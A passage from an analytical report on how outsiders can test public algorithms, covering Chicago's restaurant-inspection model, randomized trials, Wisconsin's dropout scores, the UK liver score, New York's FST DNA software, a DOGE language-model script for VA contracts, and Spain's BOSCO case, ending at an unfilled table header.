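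Results from a random sample are the most direct evidence because they show what staff find when the scores don't determine where they look. The agency should publish them by group, next to the results of the checks that the scores prompted. If a group dominates those checks but has no more errors than others in the random sample, the scores are probably directing staff to the wrong places. Police cannot easily take a random sample of crimes, so outsiders have to use surveys instead, as Lum and Isaac did.

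Sample size limits which groups outsiders can check. In one of CNAF's surveys, about 960 of the 6,000 files would belong to single parents, enough to estimate their rate of large overpayments to within about three percentage points. A group making up 2% of recipients would have only 120 files and a margin of about seven points, so outsiders would need several years of results to detect anything but a large difference.

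## Testing claims about what would have happened without the model

Chicago's best-known claim about its restaurant model is that it helps inspectors find critical violations about seven days sooner than they would have without it. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the model, but outsiders can use the published data and code to see how the developers estimated the figure and what they had to assume.

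### Where the seven days come from

The test covered the 1,637 inspections of September and October 2014, which found critical violations at 258 establishments. After the visits were over, the developers reassigned their dates by risk score, highest first, keeping the number of inspections each day and the inspector for each visit the same. Then they compared the old and new dates of the 258 visits that had found critical violations.

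Kannan and colleagues report that the new dates were 7.438 days earlier on average. Inspectors actually reached 141 of the 258 establishments (55%) in the first half of the test, while the reordered list put 178 (69%) in that half. The City of Chicago presents the difference as 37 more establishments that inspectors would have cited in the first month.

An example with five restaurants shows the arithmetic. One inspector visits one restaurant a day and finds violations at B, D and E.

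| Restaurant | Risk score | Violation found | Actual day | Day after sorting by score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | No | 1 | 4 | – |
| B | 5% | Yes | 2 | 5 | 3 days later |
| C | 15% | No | 3 | 3 | – |
| D | 40% | Yes | 4 | 1 | 3 days earlier |
| E | 30% | Yes | 5 | 2 | 3 days earlier |

The average gain is (3 + 3 − 3)/3, or one day. Customers at D and E benefit, while customers at B are exposed to the hazard for three more days.

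In Chicago's test, the changes in visit dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.156 days. If they followed a bell curve, about 38% of the restaurants with violations would have been visited later under the model. The average gain is still too large to be explained by chance. Its standard error is about 1.6 days (25.156 divided by the square root of the sample size, 258), so the margin of error is roughly three days either way.

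This was a fair test of how well the model ranks restaurants, because the developers had fitted the model to earlier inspections and the inspectors had no scores to influence them. But no inspector in Chicago followed the model's order, so the test had no equivalent of the treatment group in a medical trial. The city's name for the test, "double-blind retrodiction", makes it sound like such a trial.

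Public accounts soon dropped the distinction. Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* reported that inspectors had visited the riskiest restaurants first during the two-month test. Thompson told PBS viewers that inspectors found violations about seven days earlier than before. Even Schenk, Chicago's chief data officer when the city built the model, described the test as a "citywide experiment" in which inspectors found violations 25% faster.

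Data-Smart City Solutions correctly called the test a simulation, but explained the seven days as a 25% improvement converted into time, apparently a quarter of a month. The figure is actually the average change in date, and its closeness to a quarter of a month is a coincidence. The City of Chicago gave the simulation as the reason for putting the model into use.

### Whether the violation would have been there

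The developers assumed that a violation found on one day would have been there on any other day of the test, and that a restaurant found clean would have been clean throughout. Kannan and colleagues call this the time invariance assumption.

Suppose restaurant D's fridge broke down on day 3 and the inspector found the problem on day 4. Under the model's order, the inspector would have visited on day 1, when the fridge still worked, and missed the problem. The next routine visit might have been six months or more away. The simulation still counts D as a violation found three days earlier. Without D in the count, the gain at E and the loss at B cancel out.

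Whether an earlier inspection would have found the same violation depends on the type of violation. A restaurant without a proper hand-washing sink in October probably lacked one in September, but a tray of lukewarm chicken may be gone by the evening. Food at the wrong temperature was the most common critical violation in Chicago.

Kannan and colleagues found that violations for food temperature and for food storage facilities were more frequent in summer. They checked this with 8,783 inspections at the 51 most common restaurant chains, controlling for the chain. Both violations were again more common in warmer months.

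The model uses the day's high temperature as an input, so its developers evidently expected heat to matter. This conflicts with the simulation's assumption that the date of a visit makes no difference. Over two months, the effect is probably small. Under the published weight, a day that is 30°F warmer multiplies the odds by e^0.15, or 1.16, which raises a 14% risk to 16%. The assumption would be harder to defend over a whole year, when reordering the visits could move one from July to January.

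The time of day can also affect an inspection's result. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes research by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, who found that inspectors cite 3.2% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day. A new schedule changes which restaurants are inspected late in an inspector's day, when the inspector is tired.

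### Whether inspectors could have followed the new order

Singh and colleagues object, more practically, that the simulation lets any visit move to any date even though each visit belongs to a particular inspector. If the purple inspectors' visits all come first, it is unclear whether the other inspectors would wait for them to finish, or what the purple inspectors would do afterwards.

In the test data, all 99 restaurants with the purple label were in the first 234 places. The two months had about 43 working days, with an average of 38 inspections a day, so the whole department would have reached place 234 early on the seventh day. If the label refers to the inspector making the visit, as it seems to in these data, the purple inspectors would have had to make about 16 visits a day, seven times their actual average, and then none for more than seven weeks.

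The department could give some of those visits to other inspectors, but the results would change, because inspectors in the purple group cite far more violations than others, even at the same restaurants. Many of the violations that the simulation moves to an earlier date would not have been recorded if someone else had made the visit.

Singh and colleagues conclude that gains calculated without such limits may be illusory. Two of their fairness repairs would also produce more workable schedules. Scoring without the inspector labels lets managers assign inspectors afterwards, and reordering within clusters preserves each cluster's daily workload, although it still ignores travel time. Both repairs are slower than the city's order in the simulation, so the achievable gain was probably less than seven days.

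### Complaints before and after 2015

Kannan and colleagues also looked for a benefit in the records from after the model's launch. Nobody knows when a restaurant would have been inspected under the old system, so they couldn't compare dates. They used complaint inspections instead, which the department carries out when someone reports a problem. They reasoned that if routine inspections were catching hazards earlier, fewer would be left for customers to complain about. The hit rate of complaint inspections should then have stayed the same or fallen after January 2015, and the hit rate of routine inspections should have stayed the same or risen.

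Both rose, and in routine inspections, citations became more frequent for food temperature, food storage, employee hygiene, toilets and hand-washing facilities, and less frequent for cross-contamination. Kannan and colleagues suggested that openings and closings had changed the mix of restaurants, or that better training had made inspectors stricter. Health department officials said changes they had made after feedback from the state could also explain the rise. The officials were particularly interested in the chart of hit rates because they did not compare the rates that way themselves.

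If the changes made inspectors stricter, they could have hidden a real benefit from the model. Suppose complaint inspections used to find a violation 20% of the time, and the model reduced this to 18%. If inspectors also became a quarter more likely to write a citation, the recorded rate would rise to 22.5% even though the model had worked.

The test would have been weak even if inspectors had not changed. An effective model might reduce the number of complaints without changing the share that inspectors confirm. If complaints fell from 100 to 70 and confirmed violations fell from 30 to 21, the hit rate would stay at 30%. The expected effect is also small. If a hazard would otherwise last for the six months between inspections, finding it seven days sooner shortens customers' exposure by only about 4%. The other changes of 2015 could easily hide an effect of that size, so the rise in complaint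 hit rates is not good evidence that the model failed.

### Problems with hit rates

The rise in routine hit rates is no better evidence that the model succeeded. Changing the order of a fixed set of inspections can't change how many of them find a violation. Data-Smart City Solutions wrote in 2015 that inspectors would still find violations at about 15% of establishments, only faster. The model could raise the yearly hit rate if inspectors ran out of time and skipped restaurants with low scores, but the city didn't claim that benefit.

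Kannan and colleagues object to using the hit rate as a measure of success. A rise can mean that inspectors have become better at finding hazards, or that kitchens have become more dangerous. Inspections are supposed to prevent violations, so a programme that worked well would eventually find few of them. It is also unclear how closely violations track illness. Singh and colleagues cite a study from Seattle and King County in which restaurants with worse inspection scores were likely to have more outbreaks, and one from Miami-Dade County that found no correlation.

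Comparing the hit rates of two programmes can be misleading. Chicago tried FINDER, which used Google search and location data to flag restaurants whose customers later looked up symptoms of food poisoning. From November 2016 to March 2017, 52.3% of the inspections it prompted found violations, compared with 22.7% of routine inspections. But FINDER prompted only 132 inspections, which works out at about 69 restaurants with violations, while the 9,495 routine inspections found more than 2,100. Routine inspections can also find a hazard before anyone gets sick, whereas FINDER relies on people already being ill.

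### Cases that nobody checked

The 2014 test had the advantage that inspectors had visited every restaurant on the list. Agencies often want to evaluate a model on cases nobody examined. Suppose staff at a benefits office checked 100 of 1,000 claims, and a new model picks its own 100, of which staff had checked 20. The error rate among those 20 is a poor guide to the other 80, because staff may have chosen the 20 for reasons not in the data, such as an odd phone call. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

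Chicago had the same problem once the model was in use. The simulation reordered only the 1,637 restaurants that inspectors had visited in those two months, but the live model ranks establishments across the city. The developers had no result from the test period for a high-scoring restaurant outside that group.

A complete set of results would still not show whether acting on them did any good. An inspection shows what was wrong that day, but it can't show what would have happened without the inspection. Kannan and colleagues compare the problem to bail, where a judge has to predict what a defendant would do if released, and nobody can check the prediction if the defendant is kept in jail.

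### Random assignment

The most reliable way to deal with both problems is to assign the new treatment at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. Boston's inspections department came close to this in February and March 2016. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes how the department gave each inspector a list that combined three rankings of local restaurants. The inspectors had made one ranking themselves, another used each restaurant's average number of past violations, and the third used a more complex model that also drew on Yelp reviews. The department shuffled the top 15 restaurants from each ranking and told inspectors only that the list was a "new way of doing inspections".

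The researchers gave each violation one, two or five points depending on its severity. These were the results for the top 20 restaurants in each ranking:

| Ranking | Average points per inspection | Share of restaurants inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' own judgement | 8.19 | 61% |
| Average of past violations | 12.21 | 32% |
| Complex model with Yelp data | 12.70 | 31% |

Restaurants from the two data-based rankings had about 50% more violation points than the inspectors' own choices. An earlier estimate from past records had put the complex model's advantage at about 40%, so in this case the field result roughly matched the estimate. The difference between the complex model and the simple average was not statistically significant.

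Inspectors visited fewer than a third of the restaurants that the data-based rankings recommended. This partly brings back the selective labels problem, because they may have picked restaurants they already suspected. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had mainly visited those near the top of each ranking and found only small differences, but inspectors could still have suspected some restaurants for other reasons. For the complex model's full list to average only 8.19 points, the restaurants that inspectors skipped would have needed to average about 6.2, half the figure for those they visited. That gap is large, so selection probably explains some of the 50% but not all of it.

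The city also gained less because inspectors did not always follow the recommendations. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), a later draft on the same pilot, found little sign that they departed from the recommendations for a good reason, such as saving travel or reaching overdue restaurants. Chicago's simulation assumed that inspectors would follow the list exactly.

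A similar experiment in Las Vegas compared ordinary inspections with ones that software chose by looking for signs of food poisoning in social media posts. *Deploying nEmesis* (Adam, Kautz and colleagues, 2016) reports that the software's choices were 63% more effective at identifying problem venues, and that using it for every inspection would prevent over 9,000 cases of foodborne illness a year. The 9,000 is an extrapolation to a city where the software chooses every inspection, whereas the 63% comes from inspections that took place.

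Measuring the harm itself is better where possible. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly varied whether child protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which reports to investigate. With the algorithm, child injuries fell by 29%, and hospital admissions related to maltreatment also fell. Injuries are a more convincing measure than hit rates because a stricter worker can't change them just by recording more problems.

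Random assignment can also reveal harms that a simulation would miss. In Peru, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested an algorithm that assigned cases to analysts at the environmental enforcement agency. It reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points, because managers had been giving the complex cases to experienced analysts and the algorithm did not. Singh and colleagues worry about this kind of difference between staff in Chicago.

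Chicago could have run a real trial with about as many inspections as it used for the simulation. It could have taken each inspector's list for two months and scheduled half the restaurants by score and half at random. With dates spread evenly over the period and violations at 16% of restaurants, about 1,200 inspections would give an 80% chance of detecting a seven-day difference. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many, still only about half the routine inspections the city carried out in the five months of the FINDER comparison.

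### A cut-off in Wisconsin

When an agency has not assigned anything at random, researchers can sometimes use a cut-off in the score instead. Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate their probability of graduating from high school on time, and labelled their risk as low, moderate or high. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied four year groups with about 215,000 pupils.

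The scores ranked pupils well. Almost 97% of those with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk. But these figures don't show that the warnings helped anyone. If schools had helped every pupil with a high-risk label graduate on time, the high-risk predictions would have looked wrong.

To estimate the effect of the labels, Perdomo and colleagues used the way the department assigned them. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's score, and the pupil got a high-risk label if the result was below 0.785. A pupil at 0.784 and another at 0.786 are practically the same, but schools had advice to help the first one sooner. If the label makes a difference, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, and it fits an equation to the pupils close to the line:

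G = a + τH + bd + cdH

G is 1 if the pupil graduates on time and 0 if not. H is 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for a moderate one, and d is the score's distance from the cut-off. The terms with b and c allow graduation to rise or fall gradually with the score on each side, so τ is the size of the jump at the cut-off.

Among 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, the estimated effect of the high-risk label was a 4.8 percentage point increase in the graduation rate. That would be a big improvement, roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. The estimated jump between low and moderate risk was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

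The estimate applies only to pupils near the line. Pupils with much lower scores might have gained more or less from the extra attention. The estimate also measures the effect of a high-risk label compared with a moderate one, while the state would presumably want to know the effect of the whole system compared with having none. Chicago's model only ranks restaurants, with no fixed score at which their treatment changes, so outsiders couldn't easily use the method there.

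If the labels had little effect, the reason may be how schools used them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never prescribed how schools should act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. The system ran until 2023. In a randomised trial elsewhere, described by Perdomo and colleagues, early warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

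Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have directed help just as effectively without individual scores, using only facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average income. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Their argument depends on help working equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If some pupils in a struggling school respond much better than others, individual information might still be useful, though a dropout score would not necessarily identify those pupils.

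### CNAF's planned comparison

In a January 2026 note, CNAF says it will compare the results of its benefit model with those of two simple alternatives, a random selection and a selection of the households with the highest total payments over six months. For each method, it will report how many files contain a target overpayment, how many contain any overpayment, and the average and median amounts of overpayments and underpayments.

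CNAF's published sample gives a rough baseline for judging the model. Checking files at random should find a target overpayment in about 18% of them, and checking only households that receive more than 1,400 euros a month should find one in about 33%. If checks prompted by the model found target overpayments in only a third of files, CNAF could do as well by selecting households above that payment threshold.

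For a fair comparison, staff would have to treat all three lists the same way. They don't have to follow the model's list, so a good result could partly reflect their own judgement. If they had to check every household in the random group but could choose which ones to check from the model's list, the model would look better than it is. CNAF could avoid this by also reporting results for a random subset of high-scoring files that staff have to check regardless of their own judgement.

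It is unclear from the note whether CNAF will make separate checks on the households with the highest payments. It could instead use those already in its annual survey of 6,000 randomly chosen files, which would require no extra checks. But the model prompts checks on only about 1% of households, and the comparable group in the survey, the top 1% by payment, is 60 files. A percentage based on so few files has a margin of error of up to 13 points, so CNAF would need to combine several years of surveys to tell a modest advantage from chance.

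## Finding errors in formulas and code

Testing whether a model is fair or useful usually takes records of many cases, but other faults show up in a single absurd result or a few lines of code. Sometimes outsiders can find these faults without the program, as when campaigners in Spain found that the BOSCO software was refusing electricity discounts to people who qualified. More often they need the formula, the source code or the instructions that staff gave the system.

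### The UK's liver score

When a donated liver becomes available, the UK's National Health Service (NHS) ranks the patients on its waiting list with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. Staff offer the liver to the patient with the highest score, and then to the next if that patient declines. The formula, in use since 2018, takes seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient and makes two estimates:

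score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both estimates cover only the next five years, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* A patient who would live another 40 years with a new liver counts as living for five. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first estimate is about 4.5 years for most groups. The score therefore depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant.

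Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and a 60-year-old would live one. With a transplant, both would live 4.5 of the next five years. The score is the difference, 1.5 for the 30-year-old and 3.5 for the 60-year-old, so the 60-year-old gets the liver. But if the 30-year-old would live 35 years with the transplant and the 60-year-old 12, the true gains are 32 and 11 years. The NHS designed the score to measure benefit, though one can argue for helping the patient who would die first.

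A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the formula came into use. To object, its members needed to know only what the formula would predict, not its weights. The developers had chosen five years because data on longer survival were not readily available. In 2023 Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

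The algorithm's problem with cancer was harder to spot. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to The Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues added liver cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease. The cancer should have lowered their predicted survival without a transplant, but it typically raised it, by a factor of 2.08 for a small cancer and 1.49 for a large one.

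The effect on a patient's score could be large. A patient whose estimated survival is 4.5 years with a transplant and 1.5 years without one has a score of 3. If a small cancer raises the estimate without a transplant to 3.1 years and leaves the other unchanged, the score falls to 1.4. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. They were also 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated.

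The NHS had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data, so there was no single weight for cancer that a reader could recognise as wrong. Finding the fault required putting the same patient through both models. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

A reader's comment under their essay describes a reply in The Lancet by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. That may explain how the pattern got into the data, but not why a patient should be predicted to live longer without a transplant if they had cancer as well as the same liver disease.

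In 2022, before the letter appeared, the NHS revised the score to correct the bias against cancer patients but kept the five-year limit. In the scheme's favour, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. The formula may not explain all of the improvement, since the NHS replaced regional waiting lists with a national one at the same time.

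The NHS could reduce the age bias by collecting data on longer survival or by adjusting the scores to give younger patients a larger share of livers. A committee called the Liver Advisory Group can make these changes, but it is unclear whether it has changed the five-year limit since 2024. *From prediction to practice*, a 2026 review of AI in liver transplant care, still uses the cancer result to illustrate the risks of prediction models.

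Publishing the formula also helped at least one patient directly. NHS staff repeatedly told Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, that she would not understand the score. She learned how it treated people like her from an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and co-author of the Lancet letter.

### New York's DNA software

New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) is a statistical tool that does not forecast anything. The city's crime laboratory, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, used it to judge whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixture from two or three people, such as the traces on a gun. The program calculates a likelihood ratio:

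LR = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability of the DNA results if an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead

The laboratory's manual, *Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner, 2021), describes the ratio as a measure of how strongly the results support one scenario over the other. The laboratory calls a ratio between 1 and 10 "limited" support for the suspect's involvement, 10 to 100 "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "strong" and anything higher "very strong".

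The ratio compares how well two scenarios explain the DNA results. It is easy to misread because the probability that a person's DNA is present also depends on the other evidence. Prosecutors accused Kevin Johnson of possessing two guns, and the ratio for one of them was 156. ProPublica reported this as meaning that the DNA was 156 times more likely than not to include Johnson's. But if the other evidence put the chance that his DNA was there at 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 156 would raise it to only about 14%.

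FST compares DNA at 15 places in the genome, called loci. People carry different variants, called alleles, at each locus. The program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios together.

The laboratory started using FST in April 2011. According to *People v Burrus* (Chun, 2023), a New York judge's ruling in a murder case, staff noticed a mathematically impossible negative ratio on the second day. A programmer had accidentally deleted a few words of code while making other changes. The laboratory restored the code and added a new function to prevent negative ratios.

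*Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) explains the new function's rule. For each of four population groups, the program adds up the frequencies of the alleles found at a locus. If the total exceeds 97% in any group, the program ignores that locus for all four.

Such a locus usually provides little evidence, because almost anyone's alleles would be among those found. The locus matters when the suspect's alleles are missing from it. Suppose the other 14 loci give a combined ratio of 200, and the last one gives 0.04 because the suspect does not match. The full result is 200 × 0.04 = 8, or "limited" support, but leaving out the last locus raises it to 200, or "strong" support.

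The laboratory did not report the new function to the state commission that had approved FST, and the program did not alert analysts when it dropped a locus. For years the laboratory refused to show defence lawyers the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered it to give the code to Johnson's lawyers, whose expert, Nathaniel Adams, reported the function. Caproni lifted the secrecy order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica put the code online. By then the laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 cases.

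### How much the hidden function mattered

With the code online, outsiders could measure the function's effect. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) ran FST with the function on and off, using 439 mixtures that the laboratory had made for its own tests. The program dropped at least one locus in 104 of them (23.7%). They then compared the mixtures with the people whose DNA was in them, and the function changed the category of support in 36 of 1,245 comparisons (2.9%).

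They also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them. These 28,000 comparisons matter most for innocent suspects. Switching the function on created five false inclusions, meaning ratios above 1 for people whose DNA was not in the mixture, and removed five others, so the total stayed at 23.

Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards including innocent people, but their evidence is mixed. They point out that false inclusions made up 0.08% of their comparisons, against 0.03% in the laboratory's original study. However, the rate was also 0.08% with the function off, so the difference comes from the mixtures they chose. Their table of category changes for non-contributors, as labelled, has 73 results moving towards exclusion and 43 towards inclusion. The labels are probably the wrong way round, because the numbers match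 the paper's text only if the labels are swapped.

The laboratory answered that it had no duty to report the function because the function did not change FST's method. It had rerun some of its earlier tests after the change and compared the results with 1,246 non-contributors. Its assistant director, Craig O'Connor, testified that nearly all the non-contributors in Matthews and colleagues' charts still had ratios well below 1. Buckleton and Curran, who testified for the prosecution in the same case, said that the function did not consistently favour either side and that comments in the code described it openly.

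The state's DNA Subcommittee, which reviews laboratories' methods, found no merit in a 2017 complaint from defence lawyers about FST. Neither side's experts were entirely detached. The laboratory's staff were defending their own program, and Matthews's co-authors included Adams and one of the defence lawyers in the murder case.

The average effect was small, but that matters little to a defendant whose result changed. The laboratory could not have known how often this would happen in casework without measuring it, and defendants could not check because they did not know the function existed.

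People also disagree about whether reading the code was necessary. Davis Elson's *State’s Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, a New Jersey prosecutor's 2021 filing against the release of another DNA program's code, quotes an article in which Buckleton, Curran and others write that testing led to the function's rediscovery and the code only confirmed it. Even if they are right, outsiders needed a working copy to test, which the laboratory had also refused to give defence experts.

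### A script for cancelling contracts

In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a different kind of system, built on a general-purpose language model, to review its contracts. An executive order had given agencies 30 days for the review, and the VA had at least 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a script that sent contracts to the model with written instructions, called prompts. The system relied on the model to interpret these prompts and was not fitted to past decisions about which contracts the VA needed.

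Lavingia finished the first version of the script on the second day of the job. It prompted the model first for details such as the contract's value, then to label the contract "munchable" if the VA could cancel it. The script marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable. ProPublica obtained the code and prompts, asked experts to examine them, and found several faults.

The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. That text often contained little about the work. In one case the model returned "not found" for every detail, then treated the contract as administrative support and marked it munchable. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

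The model also got basic facts wrong. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were in public spending databases, so the script didn't need a language model to get them.

The prompts instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but they did not define important terms such as "core medical/benefits". The model marked internet service for VA offices as "munchable" because the service was several steps removed from patient care. The model also had no information about normal prices or available staff, although it had to judge whether prices were reasonable and whether VA staff could do the work.

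Someone had added clarifications to the prompts after earlier runs, but only to correct cases where the model had marked too few contracts. The experts could see this bias from the wording alone. Lavingia thought a colleague at DOGE had probably complained that the script was not aggressive enough.

Lavingia accepted that the script had made mistakes and blamed a lack of time and the older models available through the VA. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent" and said that its staff reviewed each decision several times.

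By June 2025, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This does not establish that the script caused the cancellations. Many VA employees said they could not see who made the final decisions.

### What each discovery required

| Fault | Material needed to find it | Further material needed to judge its effect |
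|---|---|---|
| Liver score undervalues long survival | Definition of what the score predicts | Full formula; realistic patient details |
| Liver score treats cancer as prolonging life | Full formula; simulated patients | Records of who received livers |
| FST ignores some loci | Source code, or a working copy and suitable samples | Working copy; mixtures with known contributors |
| Contract script cuts off documents | Script | Full contracts; the model's answers |
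| Contract script reports wrong values | The model's answers; contracts or spending records | Records of how staff used the values |

The published formula was enough to find the liver score's faults because they were in the formula itself. A formula would not have been enough for FST, where the program did something that its published description left out. Readers could tell from the VA script's prompts which instructions were vague, but they needed sample contracts and answers to find out how the model had interpreted those instructions.

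Lavingia had posted a version of the script on GitHub in late March 2025, more than two months before ProPublica's report. Readers could have found the 10,000-character limit there. But the ceiling-lift mistake would have been much harder to find without the list of flagged contracts, which ProPublica got from a source.

### Matching published code to the running system

Each of these findings is about a particular version of a system. If an agency publishes one version and runs another, outsiders may criticise a fault that staff have already fixed or miss one that staff have since introduced. Chicago's public restaurant code, for example, has not changed since 2019, so it may differ from what the city uses now. An agency could also publish a tidy version and use a worse one.

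FST shows how hard it is to settle this afterwards. Matthews and colleagues tested version 2.5, but the laboratory never released the code from before the new function was added, so they imitated it by switching the function off. That would not reproduce any other differences between the versions. O'Connor testified that two more versions had followed FST's launch in 2011, and Adams had seen no record of the changes. A defendant would need to know which version analysed a particular sample, and when.

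Ordinary audits may not find errors in formulas or code. Chun describes a four-day outside audit in 2012, after which the auditors wrote that the laboratory had made no software upgrades since 2010. But the laboratory had introduced FST and then changed it in 2011. The auditors checked protocols and case files but did not run the software.

A version record is the simplest remedy. Programmers often store code in a system that saves each version and gives it an identifier calculated from its contents. Matthews and colleagues gave the identifier of the version they tested, so others can download the same files. An agency could print the identifier on every risk score or laboratory report and keep a dated list of the versions it used. Outsiders would still have to trust that the agency kept the list honestly and that nobody had rewritten it.

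Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose stronger evidence called a cryptographic commitment. It works like a sealed envelope that the agency hands over before it makes any decisions. The agency puts its program, together with a long random number, through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters:

commitment = H(program, random number)

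Changing even one character of the program produces a different string, and finding another program that gives the same string is practically impossible. The agency publishes the string with a date but keeps the program and the random number secret. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely programs and checking whether they match. If a court later orders disclosure, the agency hands over both, and anyone can recalculate the string. If it matches, the program is the one the agency committed to on that date.

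If New York's laboratory had done this in April 2011, it would have needed a new commitment a few months later for the program with the new function. Defence lawyers would have known that the code had changed, even though it was still secret, and could have asked why.

To let others verify that it used the committed program for a particular person, the agency also has to commit to the inputs and the result. A court-appointed expert could then rerun the program on those inputs and check that the result matches. Kroll and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method that lets an agency prove that the committed program produced a given result without revealing the program or the person's data. These proofs can take a lot of computing, so rerunning a sample of cases may be more practical for a large system.

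People can make a rougher check without cryptography. Someone who knows their own inputs and official score can run the published program on those inputs and compare the results. One match proves little, but a few hundred matches from varied cases would be good evidence that the published program is the same as the one in use. This check could still miss rare differences, such as a function that only affects unusual cases.

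The commitment has to cover everything that affects the result. For a logistic regression, that includes the weights and the code that prepares the data. For a tool like the VA script, it includes the prompts, the model's settings and the exact text the script sent. The agency usually cannot commit to the language model itself, because the supplier holds it and may replace it. The agency can record the model's version and keep every answer, but outsiders may not be able to reproduce those answers once the supplier withdraws that version.

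## Laws and court rulings that require disclosure

A version record or a cryptographic commitment is of little use unless someone can eventually force the agency to release the program. In Spain, the non-profit Civio needed seven years to win a court order for the release of BOSCO, the program that decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill. Most disclosure laws only require agencies to describe their systems, which seldom lets anyone test them.

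### How BOSCO decides

Spain's energy ministry wrote BOSCO in-house and put it into service in November 2017. Customers apply through their electricity company, which enters the application into the program. BOSCO checks the details against government records and returns a green or red flag, which the company passes on unchanged.

Unlike the models in Chicago and France, BOSCO has no training data and no weights. It applies criteria from a royal decree of October 2017 that leave no room for judgement. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, a legal analysis of the case, sets them out. The applicant must be a private customer on the regulated tariff at their main home, and must also meet any one of four conditions:

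eligible = T and (I or F or P or M)

T is true if the applicant meets the requirement about the tariff and the home. I is true if the household's yearly income is no more than 1.5 times the IPREM, an official income index. F is true if the applicant has a large-family certificate, and M is true if someone in the household receives the state's minimum income benefit. P is true if the household lives on minimum retirement or disability pensions and receives at most 500 euros a year from other sources.

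Under this rule, a large family with an income above the limit still qualifies, because F is enough. A program that tested income first and stopped when an applicant failed that test would reject the family. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, a report on the case by a Berlin research group, gives a similar example. A retired widow with an income above the limit might be entitled to the discount because of her status, but BOSCO would reject her automatically.

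### What Civio found without the code

Civio, which investigates public bodies, helped Spain's markets regulator build a simpler eligibility checker in 2018. Civio then received dozens of calls from people whose applications BOSCO had wrongly rejected. According to El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results, source code and any other document showing how it worked. The ministry did not answer.

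Civio complained to the Transparency Council, which reviews refused requests. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* lists the ministry's documents, which included a functional analysis and use cases describing what BOSCO is supposed to do. Civio used these design documents to show that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified. According to Wisner Glusko, the faults were in how it treated widows and large families.

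It is unclear how many people lost money this way. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount. The Free Software Foundation Europe's article *The social value of the freedom to study source code* puts the figures at close to 1.5 million out of 4.5 million. Neither pair of figures measures BOSCO's errors, because many people never applied. Civio blames the low uptake on the complicated process and poor information as well as the software. Counting the wrongful refusals would require the records of rejected applications, which are not in the code or the design documents.

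The design documents could reveal mistakes in how the ministry had designed its rules, but not mistakes a programmer had made when coding them. Civio therefore kept asking for the code.

### Seven years of refusals

| Date | Who decided | Decision on the code | Main reasons |
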